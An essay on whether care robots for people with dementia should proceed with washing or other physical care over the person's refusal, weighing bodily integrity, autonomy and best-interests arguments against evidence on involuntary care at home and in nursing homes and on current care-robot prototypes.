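# Whether a robot should proceed with physical care over a person's refusal

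## Physical care, refusal, and what robots can do now

Physical care is help with washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet or moving from bed to chair for people who can no longer manage these tasks alone. Relatives and paid carers give nearly all of it. Many of the people who need it have dementia, a progressive loss of memory, reasoning and language. Some of them refuse care by saying no or pushing the carer's hands away, and the carer then has to decide on the spot whether to continue. Engineers are now building robots for the same tasks. A robot that washes or lifts people will need rules for responding to a refusal, including what to do when a relative or nurse tells it to continue.

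### A hair wash and a wound

Suppose a woman in her eighties with advanced dementia lives at home. Her daughter looks after her, and a district nurse visits most days. A robot by her bed reaches out to wash her, and she pushes its arm away and says no. Her daughter and the nurse both tell the robot to carry on.

The push, the word and the two instructions are the same in two versions of this case, but the harm that stopping could do is different. In the first version, the robot has come to wash her hair, and waiting until tomorrow, or until Sunday, will lead to nothing worse than greasy hair. In the second, she has soiled herself, and the skin at the base of her spine has broken. Faeces can infect an open wound, and the risk grows the longer they stay there.

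*No Decision About Me Without Me* (Bleijlevens, Hamers and Capezuti, 2020) describes people with cognitive impairment who resist bathing, dressing and toileting because the care seems unnecessary or unwelcome to them, and carers who must then either force hygiene care on them or respect the refusal.

A daughter who says "carry on" may well have let an earlier wash go, and it would be a mistake to think her callous. Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2021), in *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, interviewed ten family carers about 13 relatives with dementia. Forced hygiene had occurred in nine of the 13 situations. The carers said they felt responsible day and night and expected blame if something went wrong. Many had also tried gentler approaches, holding back and waiting in eight situations and trying to talk it through in seven.

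*District nurses' experiences with involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* (Moermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2023) describes 34 cases from 16 Belgian district nurses, 24 of which involved forced hygiene. In 14 of the 34 cases the nurse had shared in the decision, and she always came to regard the care as appropriate, though often after some distress. In the others the family had generally decided without her. She often thought the request was wrong and tried to negotiate a compromise, but the family mostly held firm, and she did what they asked and found it hard to live with. The researchers chose nurses who had experience of such care, so these counts don't show how common it is. A robot built simply to obey the family would also carry out the care, but without trying to negotiate a compromise first.

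### The terms

A refusal is any "no" to a care task, expressed in words or physically, whether or not the person is able to make the decision. Resistance to care is a narrower term for opposition during the task itself, such as pushing, gripping, turning away or shouting. A woman who says no before the robot touches her is refusing, and if she then shoves its arm during the task, she is also resisting. Neither term specifies the reason, and a shove may come from pain or cold as easily as from a considered wish.

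Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A woman might be able to decide that she does not want her hair washed but unable to understand what an infected wound would do to her. She might also be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make by evening.

Someone who lacks capacity cannot give legally valid consent, but she can still assent by cooperating willingly, for example by leaning her head back over the basin. Others decide for her by the standard of best interests, which counts her wishes and feelings as well as her welfare, so her refusal still carries some weight. People who appeal to best interests sometimes wrongly treat health as the only consideration.

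Involuntary care is care given without the person's consent or against their resistance. Most researchers call it "involuntary treatment". It need not involve force. Crushing a tablet into someone's jam without their knowledge is involuntary care. Taken literally, the definition also covers washing the hair of a woman who plainly enjoys it but lacks the capacity to consent. To avoid this problem, researchers count particular measures, and their totals depend heavily on which ones they choose.

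### How often people already receive care against their will

The fullest figures for care at home come from *Involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* (Mengelers, Moermans and colleagues, 2020), which combined two surveys of people with a formal diagnosis of dementia who received professional home care. One survey covered 627 people in the south of the Netherlands in 2014, and the other covered 217 in eastern Belgium in 2017. Case managers and district nurses filled in a questionnaire about each of their clients. Of the 844 people, 428 (51%) received at least one form of involuntary treatment. The share was 68% in Belgium and 45% in the Netherlands.

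That headline figure includes many things a washing robot would never do. The survey covered physical restraint, psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on mood, thought or behaviour) and "non-consensual care". Of the people who received any of these involuntarily, 83% received non-consensual care, 41% drugs and 18.5% restraint. But non-consensual care included putting medicines out of reach (209 instances), taking away car keys and shutting off the gas. Forced hygiene, the closest match to what a washing robot would do, accounted for 100 instances, and forced food or drink for 21.

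If each instance of forced hygiene involved a different person, about 12% of the whole sample, or one person in eight, were washed against their will. The share was roughly a quarter among the Belgians and 7% among the Dutch. For the washing robot, the 12% figure is more relevant than the 51% figure.

The difference between the two countries is hard to interpret because the survey recruited people differently in each. The Belgians entered through a home nursing service and had to show disorientation in time and place, while the Dutch entered through case managers, who coordinate care. After Mengelers and colleagues adjusted for dependency, cognition, living situation and the strain on the family, the odds of involuntary treatment were 1.65 times as high in Belgium (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.69), which is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. The odds were also higher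 for people who had poorer cognition, were more dependent in daily tasks, lived alone or had a more burdened family carer, so the woman in the example is close to the typical case.

The people giving a care robot its instructions may be the same people who ask for involuntary treatment. Family caregivers had asked for it in 79% of cases, nurses in 39% and general practitioners in 30%. These shares overlap because more than one person can ask. Nurses carried it out in 58% of cases, and in Belgium nursing staff were involved in 81%. These figures cover every form of involuntary treatment, including hiding car keys, and the published data don't show who asks for forced washing specifically. Interviews with Belgian nurses suggest that families often do.

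Nursing homes show a different pattern. Biesmans, Hameleers and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Involuntary Treatment Among Nursing Home Residents in the Netherlands*, found involuntary treatment in 30% of residents overall and in 38% of those with cognitive impairment. Of the affected residents, 92% were physically restrained, while only 10%, or about 3% of all residents, received non-consensual care. Some of the difference is probably because nursing homes have bedrails on hand and their residents seldom have a stove or a car that anyone needs to disable. The low figure for non-consensual care is weak evidence that staff rarely wash people against their will. *Routinized violence* (Goodman, Funk and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and observation in Canadian care homes, describes workers giving care that residents refuse or resist, sometimes with harm to both.

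The home-care data are also getting old. The Netherlands has since introduced a Care and Coercion Act that permits involuntary care only as a last resort. Ponstein, Erkens and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and effectiveness of an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment*, still rely on the earlier surveys when they call involuntary care common, and they link it to more aggression, agitation and injury. Their own trial, in which 88 Dutch case managers each report on ten clients, should give newer numbers. For now, the 51% figure describes two regions in the mid-2010s. All of this evidence concerns human carers, and nobody has comparable counts for robots.

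### Robots that touch people in late 2026

There are few examples so far. The nearest thing to the washing robot is the G2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot. In *机器人保姆“上岗” 全国首个智能长护驿站落地上虞*, 徐 and 陈 (2026) report watching it lift the corner of a quilt, unzip clothing and wipe down a person in bed at a long-term-care station in Zhejiang province on 28 September. The station uses the robot for training and simulated service, and collects data from both to improve it. The G2's bed bath is therefore best classed as a demonstration.

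Toileting robots are the furthest along. 韩 (2026), in *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”*, reports that a mobile toilet robot went on sale in China on 24 November after trials in care homes. The manufacturer says it saves carers nearly 138 minutes a day for a user who needs help around the clock. According to 科技日报's *“赛博护工”走入养老场景* (2026), the user presses a button to call the robot to the bedside, and it cleans itself afterwards. Its designers intended it for people who move with difficulty but still know when they need the toilet. Because users have to summon the robot, they have little occasion to refuse it, so it largely avoids the question of whether to proceed over a refusal.

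Other companies promise robots that do more. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) lists humanoids from the Shenzhen firm Zuowei that are meant to help with bathing, feeding, dressing, toileting and transfers, and mentions pilots of similar products in care homes and community centres. The list does not establish how well the machines perform these tasks on frail people. According to the same article, the Japanese state programme behind the humanoid AIREC aims to produce a robot that can change a nappy by 2030. Such a robot would work very near the soiled wound in the example.

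Lifting robots remain prototypes. In August, a two-armed machine rated for 90 kg moved a man from a mock care bed to a chair during a competition at a Beijing retirement community (北京日报, *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”*, 2026). In the laboratory, AIREC has carried a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair with no human intervention (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, *Into My Arms*, 2026). Robots that turn people in bed or dress them are also at the research stage, at Waseda University in Tokyo among other places. Feeding robots have had at least one longer trial, in which a Cornell University team placed one in a home for a month (The Korea Daily, *Care Robots*, 2026).

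Much of this research uses stand-ins for the patient. *Physical Twins* (2026) presents a mechanical body with human-like joint limits for robots to practise on. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) tests bathing robots in simulation, using a simulated body whose response to touch was calibrated on a care manikin. Stand-ins are a sensible way to begin, since nobody should learn to wash broken skin on a frightened person. But while a manikin can reproduce how flesh gives under a sponge, it can't reproduce a person's wish to be left alone, which is the difficulty at issue here. APPSO similarly says of AIREC that real old people will not cooperate as obediently as the dummy in the simulator.

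Even demonstrations with people can mislead. News Arena's *Japan's caregiver robots* (2026), a May account of research in Japan, describes tests on cleared floors with engineers standing by and, in some cases, a person steering the robot remotely. It concludes that robots that feed and wash people as human carers do are still a long way off. The Zhejiang bed bath, four months later, suggests that this conclusion was a little too pessimistic about the mechanics of washing, but it does not weaken the point about controlled conditions.

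Refusal is easier when a robot doesn't need to touch the person, as with one already working in a New Hampshire flat. The wheeled Stretch 4, run by a university laboratory, reminds a man with dementia to eat lunch and drink water. Before an exercise video, it asks whether he wants to begin and tells him to answer yes or no, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). If he says no, he misses a workout, and nobody has to hold his arm. Touch also worries some prospective users. In a survey of 104 South Koreans aged 65 and over, reported by The Korea Daily, 31.7% named robots touching their body as a concern, second only to the fear that the machines would be hard to use.

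### Four answers

The robot at the bedside could follow any of four rules. It could stop whenever the woman refuses, regardless of her capacity to decide or who has told it to continue. It could proceed if she lacks that capacity and the wash is in her best interests, using no more force than the task requires. It could pause and escalate, leaving her safe and passing the decision to a human carer, even one already in the room telling it to carry on. Or it could use an ethical reasoner, software that ranks its possible actions by explicit moral rules or weights. With this software, the robot might stop washing her hair if she pushes it away but continue cleaning the wound after the same push.

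## The case for treating a refusal as a command to stop

Under the strictest of these rules, the daughter and the nurse cannot order the robot to keep washing the woman, though they can still wash her themselves. The case for the rule rests on the woman's right over her own body, the place of autonomy among a robot's values, and the claim that force from a machine is worse than force from a nurse. Hardly any of the people who developed these arguments were thinking about washing someone, and several accept exceptions that a strict rule would not allow.

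### The right to bodily integrity

English law lets an adult with capacity refuse any treatment, for any reason or none, even if she will die without it. An adult without capacity loses that veto. But a grip on her wrist may feel the same to her with or without capacity, and the argument from bodily integrity starts from that similarity. Its first premise is that everyone has a right not to have others handle their body against their will. The second is that this right protects something besides decision-making, so a person keeps it after losing the ability to decide. A robot that keeps washing a woman who is pushing it away handles her body against her will, so it infringes her right whether or not she has capacity.

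Most of the dispute is over the second premise. In *The Nature and Significance of the Right to Bodily Integrity*, Herring and Wall (2017) object that judges and scholars often conflate bodily integrity with autonomy. They argue that the right concerns how the body connects the self to the rest of the world. Interfering with someone's body therefore differs from interfering with a decision about it, and needs a stronger justification. They leave open whether a person without capacity can still have autonomy, and the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

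German constitutional law contains something close to this right. A person's "natural will" is what they want and show that they want, even if they cannot make a legally valid decision. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) held that giving confined people medical treatment against their natural will interferes with their fundamental right to physical integrity. In a later order, the court applied the same principle to any medical treatment. But the state may be able to justify the interference, in which case it does not violate the right.

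The court has even found that the state can do wrong by forbidding such treatment. Its press release *Allowing coercive medical treatment only in respect of persons under custodianship* (2016) describes a gap in the law that then prevented doctors from treating certain vulnerable patients against their natural will, however urgent the need, if the patients were in an open institution and could not move about without help. The court ruled that this breached the state's duty to protect them, a duty it derived from the same sentence of the constitution that protects physical integrity. These rulings concern medical treatment rather than washing, but the patients in the 2016 case were much like the woman in the bed, and the court did not think that respect for their bodies required leaving them untreated.

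Philosophers and lawyers who defend the right to bodily security also allow exceptions. Garwood-Gowers, in *Vindicating the right to bodily security of the incapable in research*, suggests that restricting the right is compatible with respect only where exercising it would conflict with the person's own interests or with other people's rights, and that other people's needs alone are not enough. That would rule out a forced hair wash to spare the daughter embarrassment or keep the robot on schedule, but not cleaning the wound.

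Earp (2019), in *The child's right to bodily integrity*, argues that when a person is temporarily unable to consent, such as a drunk adult, carers should postpone an infringement until the person can decide, except in some cases that cannot wait. This suits a woman whose capacity comes and goes, since washing her hair can wait until she is able to decide, but a woman with advanced dementia may never regain that ability. Earp also defines an infringement narrowly, as entering an orifice, breaking the skin or altering the body's form. Pushing a spoon into her mouth would count, but washing her hair would not, so anyone who wants the right to bodily integrity to cover washing needs a broader definition.

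In *The child's right to bodily integrity and autonomy*, Pugh separates the parts of an adult's right to bodily integrity before turning to children. One part is the power to give other people permission to touch you, which requires some understanding of what you are permitting. Another is a claim against being seized and held, which seems to require much less. A woman with advanced dementia could plausibly lose the power to give permission but still have a claim against being seized and held.

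Even if she does keep her right, the argument isn't specific to robots. If her right forbids a robot to hold her wrist, it also forbids the nurse to hold it. Anyone who thinks a nurse may sometimes finish cleaning a wound over a patient's protests must either give up the absolute version of the argument or find a separate reason to hold robots to a stricter standard.

### The UN convention's standard

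The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities contains the most ambitious legal version of the bodily integrity argument. Article 17 gives every disabled person a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity, with no condition about capacity. Article 12 requires that measures relating to legal capacity respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded from Article 12 that where people cannot establish what someone wants, even after significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than on a judgement about best interests. On that reading, the daughter has to show that her mother would want the wash, not just that it would be good for her, and the push is evidence that her mother would not want it.

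Critics object that a person's will and preferences can conflict. The woman may have been fastidious all her life and still want to be left alone this morning, which is one form of the conflict between past and present wishes. The phrase "will and preferences" does not establish which should take precedence. Someone also has to interpret them, and a daughter who believes that her mother would want to be clean can reach the same result under the new standard as under the old one.

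Others would keep the idea of capacity but reform it. According to Dove's review, *Mental Capacity in Relationship*, by the philosopher Camillia Kong, combines philosophy, legal doctrine and social research to work out what a more relational understanding of mental capacity would mean in practice. If capacity is relational, the woman's ability to decide depends partly on how the people around her speak to her and support her. A robot that stops respects her push, but stopping doesn't by itself help her work out or express what she wants.

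### Autonomy above safety

Sorell and Draper make the second argument in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014). They were members of ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a household robot, as a companion for frail people living at home. They wanted its design to promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They define autonomy as being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them, and safety as being readily able to avoid pain or harm.

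Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should normally take priority when the values conflict. Old people are as much adults as middle-aged people, whom others generally let take risks and live with the results. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair or use a walking frame should therefore be free to get up, and perhaps to switch off the robot's reminders about the frame. If every small danger justified stepping in, the person would have little autonomy left.

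The argument for stopping is that a care robot should put autonomy above safety unless the likely harm is serious. Refusing a wash is an exercise of autonomy, and missing one seldom causes serious harm, so the robot should stop.

The first premise has an exception. Sorell and Draper accept that a threat to life or physical well-being can outweigh autonomy, and they point out that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. Faeces in broken skin could well be such a threat to a woman in her eighties. Under their ranking, the robot would have to accept her refusal of the hair wash, but not clearly her refusal to have the wound cleaned.

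The deeper problem with the second premise is that Sorell and Draper assume users with only moderate physical disability and nearly complete cognitive functioning. When someone has advanced dementia, it is unclear whether their refusal is an exercise of autonomy. The robot Sorell and Draper describe also has little physical contact with users. It fetches and carries things, gives reminders, and might in principle steady someone who is standing up. Their conclusion applies best to cases like that of a clear-headed woman whose relatives want her to be cleaner than she wants to be.

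An example from Sorell and Draper gives the stop rule some support that doesn't depend on whether the person has capacity. Suppose a user tells a lifting robot to drop them over the side of a balcony. Sorell and Draper would have engineers program the robot not to comply, because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent. A washing robot normally couldn't tell whether a refusal was competent either. In both cases, the cautious response is for the robot to refrain from acting on the person's body, since someone who refuses a wash can be washed an hour later. The strength of this reasoning depends on how much the delay would harm her.

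Sorell and Draper discuss physiotherapists, who sometimes coax or even coerce patients into repeating uncomfortable movements so that they will be more independent later. They suggest that whether a robot may do the same could depend on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived. This could count against a strict rule, because it would let a competent person authorise a robot to persist. But Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, doubts that such consent would mean much, because the information is complex, the person's cognition may be failing, and relatives may press for a robot to reduce their own caring work. A woman who already had advanced dementia when the robot arrived could not have made the agreement.

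### Robots that restrain people

The best-known warnings about robots using force concern restraint. Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) describes a robot gently holding back an old person who climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard. The Sharkeys fear this could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that guided people back indoors whenever they left could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". Johnston uses the same example to ask whether preventing the fall is a net benefit, given the harm to the person's choice and dignity.

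A companion chapter, *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012), gives reasons to think a robot is worse placed than a human carer to judge when to intervene. In one example, an elderly woman opens a drawer of kitchen knives. A carer who sprang on her would normally be behaving badly, but might be doing their duty if she had severe suicidal tendencies. If she had mild dementia, even a warning might be out of place. Programmers cannot list every such situation in advance, and robots are poor at grasping social context and predicting intentions. Human carers also have legal procedures to follow when they want to restrict someone's liberty, and a robot in a private home might bypass these without anyone noticing.

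In *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, Prescott criticises the reliance on slippery-slope arguments in this debate, and the Sharkeys allow some restraint by robots. They say it would be irresponsible for a person controlling a robot not to use it to stop someone walking into heavy traffic. They are less sure about a robot acting on its own, because it might misjudge what is dangerous. In the washing case, the nurse has already examined the wound and judged the danger herself. But the robot still has to respond to the push and regulate how hard it presses, and it could get those wrong for the same reasons.

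### Force by a machine and force by a nurse

The third argument gives a reason to hold robots to a stricter standard than nurses, which the first did not. Its main premise is that force against a resisting person is tolerable only from someone who can feel that person's distress, be reasoned with, and be held accountable afterwards. A robot can do none of these things, so it should not use force, even where a nurse may.

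The main premise builds on work in the ethics of care. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) summarises a view on which good care must be attentive and competent, come from a moral agent capable of taking responsibility, and leave room for the person to respond. *Assistive Care Robots and Older Adults* (Hewitt, 2021) argues that authentic care relies on reciprocal and responsive capacities, and that socially assistive robots therefore cannot be useful caring tools. Parviainen and Pirhonen conclude that robots can take care of elderly patients but cannot care about them.

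Many people judge a machine's use of force more harshly than a human's. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, ran four experiments with about 2,150 participants. Each participant read a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medicine and a doctor has ordered a nurse, either human or robot, to make sure the patient takes it. Participants then rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale. They rated forced medication lower when the robot gave it, by about one point in the first experiment and 1.4 in the last. The first experiment found no difference between robot and human nurses who respected the refusal. Participants disapproved more of the robot's use of force whether the patient lived or died the next day.

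The team also read the story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought force would be worse, because a person would know what they were doing. Others said a patient could at least ask a nurse for an explanation or some empathy. The residents firmly held that the robot could not be responsible, and two thirds blamed the doctor or the programmer.

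These judgements are more relevant to the hair wash than to the wound, because the medicine in the story was clearly not strictly necessary. The findings also don't all agree. Participants in *Ethics 4.0* (2023) thought an agent who respected a patient's refusal was warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who overrode it for the patient's benefit. And the intuition that force is worse when a machine uses it doesn't explain why it would be worse.

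Each reason in the main premise looks weaker when considered alone. A nurse's distress does not always protect the patient. Some of the Belgian district nurses found forced care hard to live with but still gave it. A robot with good enough sensors might respond to a flinch sooner than a tired nurse would. A human in charge could answer for the care afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept a robot that collects urine samples on a children's cancer ward, provided a nurse confirms her presence and stays accountable for the result. So the argument may show only that care robots need better sensing and a responsible person in charge.

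That reply is a little hasty. The urine robot is a poor precedent for holding someone's arm, because it takes its sample from the toilet or waste bin and never touches the child. In the experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, a human doctor had usually given the order, yet participants still objected more to the robot. Replacing the doctor with an AI did not widen the gap. Having a human up the chain of command evidently did not reassure them, and the care-home residents wanted someone they could question. The argument therefore supports a ban on robots using force when no one is at the bedside to watch her face and halt the machine, but it does not establish a ban when someone is there to do so.

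Some people might prefer a machine for intimate care. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, argue that adults are used to washing and going to the toilet alone, so another person's presence can injure their dignity in a way that a robot, being only a tool, would not. This is a good reason to offer the woman a robot, but not to let it carry on after she has pushed it away, since by then she is no longer using it as her tool.

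### Leaving someone in filth

The obvious objection to a strict stop rule is that it would leave the woman lying in her own faeces with a soiled wound, which is dangerous and undignified. The Sharkeys, who also worry about robots, quote a woman whose husband spent an hour and a half in hospital asking for a urine bottle. A nurse told her not to worry because staff would have changed the sheets. He had asked for help, whereas the woman in the bed is refusing it, but neglect humiliated him even though nobody touched him.

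Defenders of the rule can reply that care need not end when the robot stops. The rule applies only to the robot, so the daughter and nurse can still wait ten minutes, try something gentler or take over. This is a good reply in the example, where both of them are in the room, but it fails at three in the morning when nobody else is in the house. The safety of a strict stop rule therefore depends on whether someone is available to step in. Sharkey and Sharkey expected commercial pressure to produce robots that let carers stay away for longer, and a family that bought one for that purpose would have no one to take over.

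Taking over may also mean that the nurse holds the woman's wrists. Someone persuaded by the bodily integrity argument will see little improvement, because a person is now doing what the robot was forbidden to do. But the change matters a good deal if force by a machine is worse than force by a person. The nurse can see that the woman is frightened, and she will have to explain herself if the family or a court asks. She may also decide to leave the woman's hair for later because she has to do the holding herself.

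## The case for proceeding in the person's best interests

The woman may also refuse a nurse who takes over from the robot, and the nurse then has to decide whether the care matters enough to continue anyway. The argument for sometimes continuing is based on the woman's welfare. She cannot understand what faeces will do to an open wound, so her "no" doesn't show that she accepts the risk of infection. If no one cleans her, she bears the consequences of a choice she wasn't able to make. Her carers share responsibility for those consequences because they took on the job of keeping her clean when she could no longer do it herself.

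Her refusal still counts in this argument, and so does any fear or humiliation that force would cause. The claim is only that leaving her without care is sometimes worse, so it matters how much harm that would do.

### What happens to skin and mouths without care

Urine and faeces inflame skin that stays in contact with them. The resulting rash, called incontinence-associated dermatitis, itches, burns and hurts, and it can lead to infection or pressure ulcers. According to research cited in *Care of incontinence-associated dermatitis in older adults* (2026), the damage can begin within 10 to 15 minutes, and people with the rash have up to ten times the usual risk of pressure ulcers.

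El Genedy-Kalyoncu, Völzer and Kottner (2026), in *Identification of risk factors and development of a multivariable prognostic prediction model*, followed 149 incontinent residents of Berlin nursing homes who did not have the rash at the start. Twelve weeks later, 20 of them (13.4%) had it. Staff were looking after all of these residents, so skin can break down easily even with care. Leaving people soiled would presumably make the rash more common, but the study could not measure by how much.

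Ottaviani, Rondanina and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pressure ulcers and frailty on long-term mortality*, found that hospitalised older adults with pressure ulcers had about 50% higher long-term mortality, after allowing for age, sex, other illnesses and frailty. *The Association Between Pressure Ulcer Development and In-Hospital Outcomes* (2026) reports that, in Korean data, the odds of dying in hospital were 2.7 times as high for admissions with ulcers. Very ill people are more likely to develop ulcers, so the ulcers may not have caused all of the extra deaths. Even so, these findings are good reasons to treat soiled, broken skin as urgent.

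Mouth problems are easier to miss. *Prevalence and impact of orofacial pain in older adults with dementia* (Cardoso, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies and estimated that 19% of older people with dementia have pain in the mouth or face. The studies varied widely, and the confidence interval runs from 9% to 31%. *Oral health and orofacial pain in people with dementia* (2018) reports that, among 101 patients observed on British hospital wards, 12% showed signs of such pain at rest and 22% while chewing. These signs were more common among patients who could no longer report pain. Someone who clamps her mouth shut against a toothbrush may therefore be reacting to the problem that needs treatment.

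Another, less certain argument for brushing is that bacteria from a dirty mouth can reach the lungs and cause pneumonia. Cochrane's *Mouth care for preventing pneumonia in nursing homes* (2022) reviewed six trials with 6,244 participants and could not establish whether professional mouth care prevented pneumonia better than usual care. Two of the trials suggested fewer pneumonia deaths with professional care after two years, but the reviewers had little confidence in this result. None of the trials compared mouth care with no mouth care, the most relevant comparison when someone refuses.

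Zimmerman, Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of a Mouth Care Program Provided by Nursing Home Staff*, tested a programme designed partly for residents who resist, in a trial of 2,152 residents of 14 American homes. Over two years, pneumonia rates were 0.67 cases per 1,000 resident-days in homes with the programme and 0.72 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. An analysis that the team had not planned in advance found 31% fewer cases in the first year. Stearns, Weintraub and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluation of an Intervention to Improve Mouth Care*, think the benefit probably faded because staff did not keep up the daily care. But the programme taught staff to win cooperation, for instance by singing or gently massaging the jaw, so even a clear benefit from brushing would have been only indirect evidence for brushing by force.

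### Nordgren's eight methods

Serious harm from missed care doesn't by itself justify holding someone down, since a carer can try many other things first. In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, the Swedish ethicist Nordgren (2017) sets out eight methods, roughly ordered by how much pressure they apply. By default, he would accept the refusal, because the care may not be necessary today or even tomorrow. Carers may try to overcome the refusal once the care is essential for survival, health or hygiene, cannot wait any longer and has no alternative. Professionals and close family should first agree that this is in the person's best interests, and on which method to use. They should consider how the person lived before dementia, although those habits aren't decisive.

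The mildest method is personalised information, which means explaining the care at a level the person can follow without talking to her like a child. The carer can also rephrase the question, asking "This is fine, isn't it?" instead of "Do you want to?", or try rational persuasion, explaining why a shower matters and reminding the person that she always liked one. Nordgren thinks all three methods fully respect autonomy and may be enough for someone with mild dementia. He is a little generous about rephrasing, since one of his examples is telling the person "this is just a test", which would be untrue of a daily wash.

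The next method is nudging, in which the carer leaves the options as they are but presents them differently, for example by inviting someone out to see the roses instead of telling her to go out. Nordgren accepts nudging because the person can still refuse, though he wonders how well it works when dementia has badly impaired the person's thinking. An incentive is an unrelated reward, such as ice cream after the shower. He would allow a modest treat in mild or moderate dementia, but he would allow an offer that the person can hardly refuse only in some cases of severe dementia. Appealing to authority, by telling the person that the wash is doctor's orders, adds pressure and may imply that she is to blame if she disobeys. He thinks it is probably justified in some cases of more advanced dementia.

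With deception and coercion, the carer takes complete control. Nordgren's example of deception is hiding crumbled pills in food when the medicine is essential to the person's health. He thinks neither method is likely to be justified for someone with mild dementia who is still partly competent. He sets the strictest conditions for coercion, which should be a last option, used if at all only in the most advanced dementia and only for very urgent and essential care. It must also be in the person's interests and as slight as possible. His example is someone who has broken a bone in a fall and refuses to go to hospital.

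Nordgren's condition about advanced dementia means that he would permit force on the people least able to understand why somebody is holding them, who may also find it the most frightening. This doesn't defeat his view, because they are also the least able to protect themselves from an infection. But it means carers can't treat severe dementia as a reason to worry less about using force.

### Forced mouth care in the Netherlands

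Dutch law specifies what "last resort" means. Carers must first look for ways to give the care on a voluntary basis, and several professionals must agree that not giving it risks serious harm. The forced care must then be proportionate to its purpose, use the least drastic means available, achieve its aim, and last no longer than necessary.

To see how carers apply such ideas, Jonker, Engelsma and colleagues (2022) ran an online survey in the winter of 2020 to 2021, reported in *Decision-Making concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Older Individuals with Dementia*. They included 309 of the 392 respondents: 269 professionals and 40 relatives or legal representatives. Each read six short cases about a person with dementia who resists or refuses mouth care. They answered yes or no to whether the problem was potentially harmful and whether they would provide the care anyway.

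| Case | Saw potential harm | Would provide care despite resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty dentures need cleaning | 85.8% | 56.0% |
| Natural teeth need brushing | 87.1% | 31.1% |
| Inflamed gums and broken teeth | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| Grabs his jaw whenever he eats | 80.9% | 53.4% |
| Dirty teeth and a broken molar | 93.5% | 48.2% |
| Wears dentures and grimaces when chewing | 93.5% | 63.4% |

In every case, many people who saw a danger would still not have acted against the person's resistance. Respondents thought dirty dentures and unbrushed teeth were about equally harmful, yet far more would have taken out the dentures. Jonker and colleagues suggest that this is because removing dentures is less invasive. If so, respondents were weighing the intrusion as well as the harm, as the proportionality test requires. Relatives and legal representatives were more willing to proceed than professionals.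 Among relatives and representatives, 55% would have brushed natural teeth despite resistance, compared with 27.5% of professionals and three of the 31 physicians.

The survey's percentages may not represent Dutch carers in general, because the team recruited largely through social media, professional associations and its own contacts. The cases also didn't specify what providing the care would involve, so one respondent may have pictured holding a hand and another a general anaesthetic. *Besluitvorming omtrent onvrijwillige mondzorg bij ouderen met dementie* (Jonker, Engelsma and Visser, 2024) reports that many respondents knew little about the law, so confusion about the rules may also explain some of the reluctance.

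Later interviews with 32 Dutch carers, nurses, doctors, dental staff and dementia case managers help to explain the reluctance (Jonker, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025, *Barriers and Facilitators Concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals with Dementia*). One carer said she would have to use some coercion to change a soiled pad, to prevent skin damage, but would not push a toothbrush into someone's mouth. A doctor said colleagues looked for alternatives when a resident refused a shower, such as washcloths for someone afraid of water, but simply stopped when a resident refused to have her teeth brushed. This was partly because staff lacked time and partly because they could see greasy hair or a wound but not a dirty mouth.

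Even dental professionals found the decision hard. One dentist would stop if two people had to hold the patient's head still, calling it "a bit dehumanizing". Another left alone a woman who had been abused when young and had refused to be touched all her life. But a dental hygienist thought it wrong to give up at the slightest resistance when a patient had spent years looking after her teeth. Several said they could not reduce these judgements to a checklist.

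They also disagreed about what counts as force. In *Caregivers' Experiences With Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals With Dementia* (2025), which draws on the same interviews, some saw rubbing a toothbrush over closed lips as prompting the person to open her mouth, while others called it involuntary care. They were just as divided over holding someone's hands. Engineers programming a robot to use force only as a last resort would have to define force precisely, even though experienced carers disagree about what it includes.

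### Best interests and staff convenience

Critics of the best-interests view worry that carers can use it to justify whatever suits them. A nurse who is running late can describe a forced wash as good for the woman when it mainly helps the nurse stay on schedule. The conditions for force partly address this worry. If the wash can wait until the afternoon, a busy morning doesn't justify holding the woman's arms now. Requiring colleagues and family to agree also makes it harder for one tired carer to decide alone.

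These safeguards work only if people follow them, and some of the Dutch professionals admitted to getting round them, particularly in home care, where it was often unclear which doctor was responsible. One way was to let a relative hold the person's hands, because the law does not bind relatives. The daughter in the example could easily end up doing this, and her agreement would then be a poor check on the nurse because she would be helping to carry out the care.

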